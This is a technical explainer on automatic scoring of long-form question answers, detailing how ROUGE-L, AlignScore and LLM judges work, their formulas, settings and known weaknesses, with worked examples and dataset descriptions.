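# Scoring long-form answers with ROUGE-L, AlignScore and LLM judges: what each measures and where they disagree

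## Long-form answers and what they are scored against

Long-form question answering means answering an open question in a paragraph or more. An example is "Why do people go bald on the top of the head but not on the sides?" *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large collection of such questions. Its human answers average 130 words, and each is only one of several valid responses.

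Grading long-form answers by hand is slow. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired subject experts to choose between pairs of answers, which took the experts 15 to 30 minutes per question. So researchers usually score answers with a program that compares the generated answer with something they take to be right (the ground truth). Three methods do this in quite different ways. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. AlignScore is a trained model that estimates how well a passage supports each sentence of an answer. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare answers.

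### Why exact matching fails

Exact match is a much simpler test that mostly works for one-word answers. The version in *Quasar* (2017) strips punctuation, spaces and articles from the answer and the reference, then checks whether the remainders are identical. It can still reject correct answers. The human testers for that dataset lost credit for typing "0" where the expected answer was "zero".

Exact match rejects more correct answers when language models write them, because the models tend to reply in whole sentences. If the question is which character an actress played and the reference is "Selina D'Arcy", exact match marks "Elizabeth Hartman played the role of Selina D'Arcy" wrong. That example comes from *CFMatch* (2024), where two annotators reviewed 250 answers and found that 52.4% were correct but included additional information of this sort. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering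 in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) examines 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected. Of these, 50.3% expressed the same meaning as the reference in different words.

Looser word matching accepts some of these but makes errors of its own. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of word-level precision and recall against the reference, and *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) gives an example of a completely wrong answer that scores 0.67. Token F1 also misses equivalents such as "twice" and "2 times", as *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026) points out. Another method checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the answer, but it accepts "Ernest Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald" as the author of *The Great Gatsby*, an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023).

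Exact match gives zero to practically every paragraph-length answer, good or bad, because two people who both understand how jellyfish get by without a brain will not write the same 130 words about it.

Researchers therefore turned to ROUGE, a summarization metric that Lin had introduced in 2004 to compare a summary with one or more reference summaries. Fan and colleagues used it for ELI5 in 2019. They acknowledged that the variety of possible answers was a problem, but still found the score useful for ranking related models. According to Xu and colleagues, Krishna and colleagues had concluded by 2021 that ROUGE was not a meaningful measure for such open-ended answers. Zha and colleagues released an alternative, AlignScore, in 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the first systematic study of another alternative, LLM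 judges, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. The texts being scored have since become much longer. In seven benchmarks that test LLM judges, the average answer length ranges from 94 to 446 tokens (word pieces). In the benchmark that Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built for *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, the average is about 9,250.

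### What "correct" can mean

Each of these methods produces a score that people may read as how correct the answer is. "Correct" could mean at least three things: the answer is true, the ground truth supports it, or it covers what the ground truth contains.

Take a question that Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, use as an example: who was the ruler of France in 1830? There were two. Suppose the ground truth contains four facts:

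- Charles X was king when the year began.
- A revolution broke out in July.
- Charles abdicated.
- Louis-Philippe took the throne in August.

Suppose also that a generated answer makes three claims: Charles X was king when the year began, a revolution broke out in July, and Charles was born at Versailles.

Support is the share of the generated answer's claims that the ground truth backs. Here that is two claims out of three, or 0.67. Coverage is the share of the ground truth's facts that the generated answer contains, which is two out of four, or 0.50. Support and coverage are forms of precision and recall, respectively, and many papers use those names.

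All three claims are true. The one about Versailles lowers support only because the ground truth does not mention where Charles was born. An answer that repeats a mistake in the ground truth, on the other hand, gets full support for it. Fan and colleagues checked 500 of the ELI5 reference answers and judged that 94.5% fully addressed the question. For the rest, about one in eighteen, a close match to the reference does not indicate a good answer.

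In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) give a procedure for measuring the two shares. A language model splits the generated answer into short claims and the documents retrieved for the question into short facts. A judge then labels each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not supported", and each fact "covered" or "not covered". Support is the fraction of claims labelled "supported", and coverage is the fraction of facts labelled "covered", optionally with more weight on the important ones. They tested six language models, and "not supported" was the most common label for every model and every dataset, well ahead of "contradicted". A low support score in this setting therefore mostly reflects claims that the retrieved documents neither back nor refute, some of which may well be true.

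The two shares can also differ widely for the same answers. GPT-4o-mini's answers to 200 varied prompts from the LongForm dataset had 33.4% support and 7.2% coverage. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do substantially better on support than on coverage. That holds for all six models on LongForm and on biographies, but on their third dataset, LongFact, three of the six had higher coverage than support. Papers often combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which hides which one is low. An answer with support 0.9 and coverage 0.3 gets 0.45, and so does an answer with the values swapped.

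Human raters make similar distinctions when the study design allows it. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, collected separate ratings for correctness (no factual errors) and informativeness (enough relevant content, without padding). The experts in Xu and colleagues' study gave only an overall preference and a written reason. They mentioned factuality most often, and they treated completeness as decisive about twice as often as crowdworkers in an earlier study did. On the baldness question, one expert preferred the answer that named a hormonal and an environmental cause over the answer that named only a hormonal one, because it covered more, but noted that both left out genetics.

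Some graders first check whether a reference supports the answer, then try to judge whether the answer is true. With a prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), an LLM judge first compares the answer with a list of reference answers. If none matches, it consults a note drawn from Wikipedia, and if the note doesn't settle the matter, it uses its own knowledge. The judge can therefore accept true answers that are missing from the list, but some of its verdicts rest only on its own knowledge.

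### Kinds of ground truth and who produces them

The most familiar thing to score against is a reference answer, a complete answer that someone wrote or approved in advance. A human-written reference may come from an anonymous forum user or a professional. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues) uses both. Its Chinese references come from exam papers by high-school teachers and university professors, and its English references are top-ranked Reddit answers. Two annotators with relevant backgrounds reviewed each reference, and the team discarded any that either annotator called invalid.

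When a question has several human answers, the usual practice with ROUGE-L is to score the generated answer against each one and keep the highest score. This gives the generated answer more than one chance to match.

A reference can also be a list of short answers, with no prose. For "Who directed Scarface?", an example in *Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering* (2022), the list contains Howard Hawks for the 1932 film and Brian de Palma for the 1983 one. Annotators compile the lists, and a program checks how many of the items appear in the generated paragraph. This measures only coverage, so a paragraph that names both directors and then invents a third film loses no points.

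A source passage was usually written for some purpose other than answering the question. *IUQ* (2026) takes its passages from Wikipedia. It cuts an article into chunks, finds the chunks most similar to each claim in the answer, and has GPT-4o label the claim correct or incorrect. Passages work well for measuring support but less well for measuring coverage, because an encyclopedia article contains a great deal that a good answer to one question should leave out.

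Model-written answers are common because they are cheap. Alpaca pairs 52,000 instructions with responses from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses a cleaned version of those responses as references, so a high score there means that an answer resembles what an older model wrote.

The last kind is a rubric, a list of criteria, often with points attached. Whoever designs the test usually writes it, ideally with expert help. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, combines a rubric with a reference solution. An LLM judge awards points on several dimensions for a total out of 100, and 50 is a pass, in line with the German state examination. Unlike the other kinds, a rubric can include criteria that aren't about facts, such as the quality of an argument.

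### Four datasets that recur

| Dataset | Questions | Where the questions come from | What can serve as ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | about 272,000 | Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum | The top-voted user answer, about 130 words |
| ASQA | 6,316 | Ambiguous factual questions from an earlier dataset, AmbigQA | A list of short answers, plus one or two long answers of about 65 words |
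| ANTIQUE | 2,626 | Yahoo! Answers | User-written answers, about 48 words, with relevance labels |
| WikiEval | 50 | ChatGPT, working from Wikipedia pages on events since 2022 | ChatGPT's answer, or the opening section of the page |

In ELI5, the reference is the answer with the most votes, and 63% of the questions have at least one other answer that passed the same quality filter. Nobody told the writers what to include. ASQA's 27 annotators were trained, took an exam, and could see the short answers as they wrote (3.4 per question on average, according to *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (2023)). Stelmakh and colleagues measured how much two human answers to the same question overlap. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average ROUGE-L was 49.6 for ASQA and only 16.9 for ELI5, even though both ELI5 answers were acceptable. They add that the shared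 list of short answers probably inflates the ASQA figure.

*ANTIQUE* (Hashemi, Zamani and colleagues, 2019) addresses this openness by collecting ratings of several answers to each Yahoo! question. Crowdworkers saw the answer that the asker had picked as best, presented as a "possibly correct answer", and rated the others from 1 to 4, where 4 means at least as good as the asker's pick, even if the content is different. In total, 13,067 answers have the top rating. Excluding the asker's picks leaves about four per question, so any single ANTIQUE reference is an arbitrary choice from several good answers.

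WikiEval comes from *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023). ChatGPT wrote each question from the opening section of a Wikipedia page, then answered it with that section as context. It also wrote deliberately worse answers, and two annotators judged which answer in each pair was better. Xian and colleagues, who use ASQA, ANTIQUE and WikiEval together, describe both ANTIQUE and WikiEval as annotated by human experts. According to the original papers, however, crowdworkers supplied nearly all the ANTIQUE labels, and the WikiEval annotators compared answers but did not write them.

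### How to test a score

To find out whether a score is any good, researchers compare it with people's judgments of the same answers. They mostly use four statistics.

- Rank correlation (Spearman's or Kendall's) compares the order in which a score puts the answers with the order that people put them in. It runs from −1 to 1, and chance is 0.
- Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs on which the score and the human raters prefer the same answer. Chance is 50%, or 33% for random guessing when a tie is a third option.
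- Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what luck would produce: observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. If luck alone gives 50% and the raters agree on 80% of cases, kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60; chance is 0.
- AUROC applies when the human label is yes or no. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and chance is 0.5.

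Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, use AUROC to test AlignScore on 33 datasets of texts labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their sources. AUROC does not need a threshold for turning a continuous score into "correct" or "incorrect", so a good AUROC does not show where to set one.

Ties can distort pairwise accuracy. When people rate two answers as tied, Chen and colleagues count the judge as correct only if it also declares a tie. A continuous score like ROUGE-L rarely gives two long answers exactly the same value, so under that rule it is marked wrong on nearly every pair that people rated as tied.

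It also matters a lot whether a correlation is computed over system averages or individual answers, because a score can separate weak systems from strong ones on average and still be nearly useless for judging a particular answer. Stelmakh and colleagues report a Pearson correlation (which uses values, not ranks) of 0.82 between ROUGE-L and people's overall impression of ASQA answers, but they computed it from only six data points, the average scores of four systems and two groups of human writers. Xian and colleagues correlated ROUGE-L with human ratings of individual ASQA answers, separately for each of seven language models, and got values between −0.02 and 0.53.

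How well people agree with each other is the benchmark for all of these numbers. In LFQA-E, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.78 on whether a reference was valid and about 0.65 on which of two answers was better. GPT-4's agreement with people, over 80% in Zheng and colleagues' study, is impressive mainly because people agreed with each other at about the same rate. Xu and colleagues' experts reached a Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's, but allows more than two raters) of 0.65 in history and only 0.40 in economics, so a weak correlation on economics questions may be due as much to disagreement among the raters as to the score.

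## What ROUGE-L computes and what follows from its formula

ROUGE-L computes a score from the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the generated answer and the reference answer. The LCS is the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. For example, "police the gunman" is a subsequence of "police killed the gunman", but "the gunman police" is not.

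Lin's 2004 paper shows why word order across gaps is worth counting by comparing two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", with the reference "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, scores them equally because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. But the second candidate swaps killer and victim. Its LCS with the reference has two words, while the first candidate's has three, so ROUGE-L correctly scores the first higher.

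### Finding the longest common subsequence

A 60-word reference has more than a billion billion subsequences, so a program can't try them all. It works up from shorter stretches of text instead. Write L(i, j) for the LCS length of the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the answer. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Summarization* gives the rules:

- If i or j is 0, L(i, j) is 0.
- If word i of the reference is the same as word j of the answer, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1.
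- If the two words differ, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

For "police killed the gunman" (down the side) and "police kill the gunman" (across the top), the rules fill in this table:

| | police | kill | the | gunman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| killed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| gunman | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom right cell holds the LCS length, 3. A 300-word answer and a 60-word reference need 18,000 cells, which a computer fills in a fraction of a second.

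### From the count to a score

Let m be the number of words in the reference and n the number of words in the generated answer. Then:

- precision P = LCS/n
- recall R = LCS/m

These correspond to support and coverage, except that they count words and not claims. Lin combines them into a weighted F-score:

F = (1 + β²)·R·P / (R + β²·P)

The larger β is, the more recall counts. Lin built ROUGE for the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of summarization contests that used a β so large that F was practically equal to recall. Most papers now report F1, which sets β = 1. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, points out that this choice had no empirical motivation.

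F1 simplifies nicely. Putting LCS/n and LCS/m into 2RP/(R + P) gives

F1 = 2·LCS / (m + n)

So the score depends only on how many words match in order and how many words each text contains.

### What word matching misses

Suppose the question is whether aspirin makes people bleed more, and the reference is "Aspirin does raise the risk of bleeding" (7 words). Here is what five possible answers score, without stemming:

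| Generated answer | Is it right? | n | LCS | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin does not raise the risk of bleeding | No | 8 | 7 | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| Aspirin does lower the risk of bleeding | No | 7 | 6 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| Most doctors know the price of bread | Irrelevant | 7 | 2 | 4/14 = 0.29 |
| Yes, it does | Yes | 3 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| People who take it bleed more easily | Yes | 7 | 0 | 0 |

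ROUGE-L ranks these answers in exactly the reverse of the correct order. The two false answers reuse the reference's wording, and the word that makes each one false lowers its score no more than any other unmatched word would. The sentence about bread gets its 0.29 from matching "the" and "of". Such matches partly explain why trivial answers can score well on ELI5. The paraphrase in the last row is true but shares no word with the reference, so it scores 0. Stemming, which cuts words down to their stems, turns "bleeding" into "bleed" and raises the paraphrase's score to 2/14 = 0.14, half the bread sentence's score.

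Of course, five hand-picked sentences don't show how often this happens with real answers. They show that the formula allows it.

A single decisive word affects the ROUGE-L score less as the texts get longer. If an answer copies an m-word reference and inserts one "not", its F1 is 2m/(2m + 1). For a reference of 130 words, the average in ELI5, that is 260/261, or 0.996.

*Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) describes four attempts to make ROUGE recognise different wordings of the same thing. ROUGE-WE compares word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what words mean) instead of looking for identical words, and ROUGE 2.0 looks up synonyms in a dictionary. None of the four became widely used. They might have raised the score of the paraphrase about aspirin, but they would not have helped with the inserted "not", because all seven words of the reference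 already have a match there.

### Length sets a ceiling

The LCS can't be longer than the shorter of the two texts. Therefore

F1 ≤ 2·min(m, n) / (m + n)

A 300-word answer scored against a 60-word reference can get at most 120/360 = 0.33, and only if it contains all 60 words of the reference in the right order. A 12-word answer scored against the same reference can't get above 0.33 either.

The maximum possible ROUGE-L F1 depends on the ratio of the two texts' lengths. If one text is k times as long as the other, the maximum is 2/(1 + k), which is 0.67 for twice the length and 0.50 for three times. The same 300-word answer could therefore reach 0.60 against a typical ELI5 reference of 130 words, but only 0.36 against a typical ASQA reference of 65. Language models often write several hundred words where a person wrote sixty, and two models can get different scores just because one writes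 longer answers. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, list several studies that use a threshold of 0.5 for ROUGE-L F1. At that threshold, no answer more than three times as long as its reference can count as correct.

Recall has no such ceiling, because n doesn't appear in its formula. But adding words to an answer can never shorten the LCS, so recall can only stay the same or go up. An answer that reads "Aspirin does raise the risk of bleeding. Aspirin does not raise the risk of bleeding." has a recall of 1. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this by giving several wrong answers alongside the right one. Padding was less of a worry in the contests that ROUGE came from, because the organizers set a target length for the summaries.

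F1 looks like protection against padding, since the contradictory aspirin answer gets only 14/22 = 0.64. At low scores, though, the protection is weak. Suppose someone adds k words to an answer and the LCS grows by j words. A little algebra shows that F1 goes up whenever

j/k > LCS/(m + n)

and the right-hand side is half the current F1. Two human answers to the same ELI5 question have an average ROUGE-L of about 0.17. An answer at that level gains from extra text as long as roughly one added word in twelve extends the match, and words like "the", "of" and "is" could do a good part of that. The gains run out eventually, because the LCS can't exceed m.

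### Order counts, even when it shouldn't

In the example about the gunman, sensitivity to order was an advantage. In a paragraph that lists several causes or pieces of advice, it mostly isn't. Take this reference for the question about baldness:

"Hormones shrink hair follicles. Genes affect who goes bald."

An answer with the same two sentences in reverse order is just as good, but it scores lower. An LCS must preserve word order, so it can include only the longer sentence, which has 5 of the 9 words, and F1 is 10/18 = 0.56. The loss is larger with more points. If an answer makes five equally long points in exactly the reverse order, and the points share no words, the score is 0.20.

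Lin noted a related weakness. The LCS counts only one best sequence and ignores any other matches. "The gunman police killed" contains all four words of the reference "police killed the gunman", in two correctly ordered pairs, but ROUGE-L counts only one pair. The sentence therefore scores 0.5, the same as "the gunman kill police".

Lin's paper also defines a version of ROUGE-L for multi-sentence summaries, which removes much of the penalty for reordering. For each reference sentence, it finds the LCS with every candidate sentence and counts the reference words that appear in at least one of these LCSs (the "union LCS"). In Lin's example, a reference sentence has the words w1 to w5. One candidate sentence matches w1 and w2, and another matches w1, w3 and w5, so together they cover four of the five words. The reordered answer about baldness scores 1.00 with this version.

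"ROUGE-L" can therefore mean either of two scores, which for the baldness answer are 0.56 (plain) and 1.00 (summary-level). In Google's *ROUGE score*, a widely used Python package, the plain version is called rougeL and the summary-level version rougeLsum. For rougeLsum, the package splits texts into sentences at line breaks. If the texts contain no line breaks and the user doesn't switch on automatic splitting, each text is treated as one sentence and rougeLsum gives the same score as rougeL. The baldness answer then gets a rougeLsum score of 0.56 instead of 1.00. Papers on summarization often report the summary-level version simply as "ROUGE-L", so their scores aren't a good basis for comparison with long-form answers scored with the plain version.

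### Settings that change the number

Stemming has the best-documented effect. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing about scientific citations, reports that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by about 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100 when earlier results were reproduced with a different ROUGE package. The new package stemmed words by default and the old one, from Hugging Face, did not. By comparison, when Kryściński and colleagues scored ten published summarization models that write their own sentences, the ROUGE-L scores ranged only from 36.4 to 38.5. The two studies used different texts, so the comparison is rough, but changing the package could apparently affect the score more than choosing among those ten models.

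Whether words are stemmed before scoring depends on the package and how someone runs it. Stemming is optional in Hugging Face's wrapper around Google's package, and Google turns it on in its own usage examples. Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score*, which imitates Google's package, leaves it off by default.

Tokenization, the step that splits a text into words, also affects the score. Google's default tokenizer replaces everything except unaccented letters and digits with a space. In the false answer "Aspirin doesn't raise the risk of bleeding", it turns "doesn't" into "doesn" and "t", neither of which matches the reference's "does", so the score is 12/15 = 0.80. A tokenizer that leaves "doesn't" whole gives 12/14 = 0.86, and one that splits it into "does" and "n't" gives 14/15 = 0.93. Google's default also deletes all Chinese text, so anyone scoring Chinese answers has to supply a different tokenizer.

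Lin's original Perl program could also remove stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of". Removing them would lower the score of the sentence about bread to zero. But if the list includes "not", as many do, the false answer "Aspirin does not raise the risk of bleeding" becomes identical to the reference and scores 1.00. Google left the option out of its package, partly because the original list of about 600 words included numbers and the names of days and months.

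When a question has several references, researchers usually keep the highest score, but they can also take the average. An answer that scores 0.30, 0.12 and 0.09 against three references would get 0.30 by the first method and 0.17 by the second. Lin's paper leaves out each reference in turn, takes the highest score among the rest, and averages the results. This makes scores for human-written summaries, which can't serve as their own references, comparable with scores for machine-written ones. Lightning AI also uses the highest score by default. *References Matter* (2025), a study of how the choice of references affects summarization scores, reports results for both the highest score and the average. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, papers often don't say which one they used.

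For open questions the highest score makes more sense, because a good answer needs to resemble only one of the good references, and averaging would lower its score for being unlike the others. But adding references can only raise the highest score, so answers of the same quality score higher on a dataset with five references per question than on a dataset with one.

Adding references doesn't necessarily make ROUGE-L better at distinguishing good texts from bad ones. Kryściński and colleagues collected extra reference summaries for 100 news articles and compared ROUGE with human ratings of 13 systems. The Pearson correlation between ROUGE-L and relevance ratings was 0.06 with one reference, 0.02 with five and 0.04 with ten. They had expected more references to help.

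### "Rogue Scores"

These problems are harder to manage when papers omit their settings or the software has errors. Grusky (2023) checked for both in *Rogue Scores*. Of the 2,834 papers using ROUGE in the review, only about 5% listed their settings, and only about a fifth gave enough detail for someone else to reproduce the scores.

Grusky then compared common ROUGE packages with Lin's original program on the same texts and found that most of them got some scores wrong. Of the citations to specific packages, 76% were to software with scoring errors. Many papers cite no package, so readers usually can't tell whether a published score is right. Grusky also showed that changing only how ROUGE was run could lift a baseline that copies the first three sentences of a news article above the best summarization systems of the time.

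There isn't much sign that practice has improved since. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) examined 110 papers from two 2023 conferences and found that 62.6% of those that used ROUGE gave no implementation details. But those papers came out in the same year as Grusky's, too early to have reacted to it, so they confirm the problem but can't show a trend. Google's package, one of those Grusky tested, hasn't changed since, and its latest version is still *rouge-score 0.1.2*, from July 2022. Hugging Face and Lightning AI both follow Google's package, which may have helped, since more people probably run the same code. They can still run it with different settings, such as with or without stemming.

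A ROUGE-L score for a long-form answer means little unless readers know the package and version, the stemming and tokenization settings, whether the variant is rougeL or rougeLsum, and how multiple references were combined. It also helps to know whether the score is F1 or recall, and how long the answers and references were.

### Why people still use it

ROUGE-L takes little computation. Santilli and colleagues say that LLM judges need significantly more computation than traditional scores. A laptop can score thousands of answers with ROUGE-L in the time a large model takes to grade a handful.

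ROUGE-L also gives the same score every time for the same texts, package and settings. It needs no model, so there is no training, no per-word fee, and no company that can withdraw it or change it without notice. Anyone can explain an odd score by checking which words matched.

ROUGE remains in use partly out of habit. In the papers that Schmidtová and colleagues examined, 76.9% of the metrics were used without a stated reason, and another 10.3% were used because earlier work had used them. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that in 2021 every paper that introduced a summarization model at the main computational linguistics conferences used ROUGE, and 69% used no other metric. Since then, newer methods have mostly been used alongside ROUGE rather than in place of it. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from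 2020 to 2025. The share that used an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, but about 95% of papers still used automatic metrics. ROUGE remained among the main ones, usually next to a score designed to capture meaning.

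## What AlignScore computes and what follows from its design

AlignScore estimates how well one text supports another, so unlike ROUGE-L it can give credit for a paraphrase. *AlignScore* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) bases the score on a relation it calls alignment. Text b is aligned with text a if a contains all the information in b and b does not contradict a. "Charles X was king" is aligned with "Charles X was king until he abdicated", but not the other way round, because the longer text adds the abdication.

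### Training

Zha and colleagues built their training data from 15 existing datasets covering seven tasks: natural language inference (deciding whether one text follows from another), fact verification, paraphrase, semantic similarity, question answering, information retrieval and summarization. They recast each example as a pair of texts with a label for how well the first supports the second. They used at most 500,000 examples per dataset, for a total of 4.7 million.

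Examples from question answering and information retrieval needed an extra step because they have three parts: a question, an answer and a passage. A separate model merged the question and answer into one statement. For instance, it turned "Why do nails get rusty" and an answer about water into a sentence that begins "Nails get rusty because water".

The model itself is RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, in versions with 125 million and 355 million parameters. It has three small output layers, called heads, because the datasets have different kinds of labels:

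- The three-way head chooses between "aligned", "contradict" and "neutral". It learns from fact verification and most of the inference data.
- The binary head chooses between "aligned" and "not aligned". It learns from paraphrase, question answering, retrieval and summarization, plus one inference dataset.
- The regression head gives a number from 0 to 1. It learns from the similarity data.

AlignScore uses only the three-way head, which did better than the other two in tests with the smaller model. Leaving out the question-answering data hurt the results most, although those examples never train the three-way head directly. They presumably help by improving the RoBERTa model that all three heads share. Leaving out the inference data, which does train the three-way head directly, improved the results on most benchmarks. Zha and colleagues suspect that the inference texts are too short to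 resemble the texts AlignScore has to check.

### From probabilities to a score

RoBERTa can read only 512 tokens at a time, and source passages are often longer. AlignScore therefore works in steps:

1. Split the ground truth into chunks of about 350 tokens, cutting only between sentences.
2. Split the generated answer into sentences.
3. For every pair of a chunk and a sentence, compute the probability of "aligned".
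4. For each sentence, keep the highest probability over all chunks.
5. Average these over the sentences.

If p(i, j) is the probability that chunk i backs sentence j, then

AlignScore = mean over j of (max over i of p(i, j))

Take the question about who ruled France in 1830, and suppose the ground truth is an article long enough to fill two chunks. The first covers the start of the year and the second covers July onwards. The probabilities in this table are invented:

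| Sentence of the answer | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles X was king when the year began. | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| A revolution broke out in July. | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Charles was born at Versailles. | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The score is (0.96 + 0.91 + 0.08)/3 = 0.65. Counting supported claims by hand gave 0.67. The two are close because the model tends to give probabilities near 0 or 1, so the average is roughly the share of sentences that the ground truth supports.

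Zha and colleagues found that splitting the document into chunks worked better than feeding it in whole, which risks cutting off the end, or comparing single sentences with single sentences, which loses evidence spread over a paragraph.

### Support without coverage

AlignScore measures whether the ground truth supports each sentence of the answer, not how much of the ground truth the answer covers. Cutting the answer above to its first sentence raises the score from 0.65 to 0.96, although the shortened answer contains only one fact out of four and doesn't mention that France had a second king that year.

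Adding a sentence raises the score whenever that sentence scores above the current average, even if it repeats an earlier one. If the answer repeats its first sentence, the score rises from 0.65 to (0.96 + 0.96 + 0.91 + 0.08)/4 = 0.73.

Averaging also dilutes errors. An answer about aspirin with nine supported sentences and one wrong dose gets about 0.90. Zhong and Litman (2025) point out in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* that some other checkers use the lowest sentence score instead of the average. That would catch the wrong dose, but it would also give a good answer a low score if the model misjudged a single sentence as unsupported.

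Dilution matters most when researchers convert the score to a pass or fail. Santilli and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5, so if every sentence scores either 0 or 1, an answer can pass with almost half its sentences unsupported.

### Absent, false and off-topic statements

The three-way head gives three probabilities that add up to 1, and AlignScore uses only the one for "aligned". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the article doesn't mention where Charles was born. The true sentence about Versailles might get 0.08 for "aligned", 0.90 for "neutral" and 0.02 for "contradict". The false sentence "Charles was still king in December" might get 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90. Both contribute 0.08 to the average, because the model's estimate of whether a sentence contradicts the ground truth isn't used in the score.

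AlignScore takes the highest probability over the chunks, so a chunk that contradicts the answer doesn't lower its score. If two retrieved documents give different dates for an event, an answer with either date can score well. Each extra chunk also gives an unsupported sentence another chance of getting a high probability by mistake.

AlignScore doesn't take the question as input, so "A revolution broke out in July" gets 0.91 whether someone asked what happened in France that summer or who ruled it. An answer made of sentences copied from the article would score close to 1 on any question. A short reply such as "Yes, it does" can score low even when it is correct, because without the question it makes no statement that a passage could support. Merging the question and the reply into a statement before scoring, as Zha and colleagues did for their training data, would fix that.

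### Sentences judged one at a time

The article supports all of the sentence "Charles X was king in January and Louis-Philippe was king in August," but each chunk supports only half. Alignment requires a chunk to contain everything in the sentence, so even a perfect model should give both chunks a low probability.

Splitting such sentences into separate facts helps a little. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested this on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combined ten datasets of statements, each paired with a document and a human label for whether the document supports it. Checkers were scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported statements they accept and the share of unsupported statements they reject, so random guessing scores 50%. Splitting statements into facts raised AlignScore's average from 70.4% to 71.5%, but it requires two to four times as many checks.

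Where the chunks begin and end also matters, and which boundaries work better apparently depends on the kind of document. Zhong and Litman split long documents by section instead of every 350 tokens. This raised AlignScore's average AUROC from 0.66 to 0.67 across five kinds of long documents, but lowered its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.59 on 50 summaries of legal opinions.

Pronouns could lead AlignScore to accept false sentences or reject true ones, because it checks each sentence without the ones before it. Take an answer that reads "Louis-Philippe took the throne in August. He had been king since 1824." The second sentence is false because Charles was the one who had been king since 1824, but a chunk about Charles would seem to support it. This may matter less in practice than expected. *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to rewrite statements so that they made sense on their own, which changed 57% of those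 taken from long-form answers in one dataset, yet AlignScore's average over the benchmark stayed at 70.4%. *MiniCheck* suggests that models guess well when the document and the statement are about the same thing.

Because AlignScore scores each sentence separately, shuffling an answer's sentences leaves the total unchanged. True sentences can therefore be arranged to imply a false sequence of events without lowering the answer's score. The MontageLie benchmark constructs its misleading texts this way.

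### Swapping the two texts

AlignScore can measure coverage if the two texts are swapped, so that it scores each sentence of the reference answer by how well the generated answer supports it and then averages those scores. Suppose the reference answer on France has one sentence for each of its four facts. With invented probabilities of 0.95, 0.93, 0.04 and 0.06, the swapped score is 1.98/4, or about 0.50, which matches the coverage counted by hand.

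Using AlignScore in reverse, to check how much of a source the answer covers, works better with a reference answer than with an encyclopedia article, because a good answer would leave out most of the article. The original validation tested only whether the source supports the text being scored.

### The original validation

Zha and colleagues tested AlignScore mainly on texts that people had already labelled as consistent or inconsistent with a source. They compared it with ROUGE-L and many trained scores. Two of the strongest rivals were QAFactEval, which makes up questions from the text and checks whether the source gives the same answers, and UniEval, which puts yes-or-no questions about quality to a language model. The table shows averages, all multiplied by 100:

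| Score | AUROC, SummaC (6 summarization datasets) | AUROC, TRUE (8 datasets not used in training) | Pearson correlation with human ratings (7 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 77.3 | 71.8 | 29.5 |
| QAFactEval | 83.8 | 79.4 | 48.6 |
| UniEval | 84.6 | 78.0 | 43.2 |
| AlignScore (355M) | 88.6 | 83.8 | 54.1 |

AlignScore also did about as well as scores based on GPT-4 at the time. Its rank correlation with human ratings was higher than theirs on two summarization datasets (0.57 against 0.54, and 0.74 against 0.69) and lower on a third (0.47 against 0.51).

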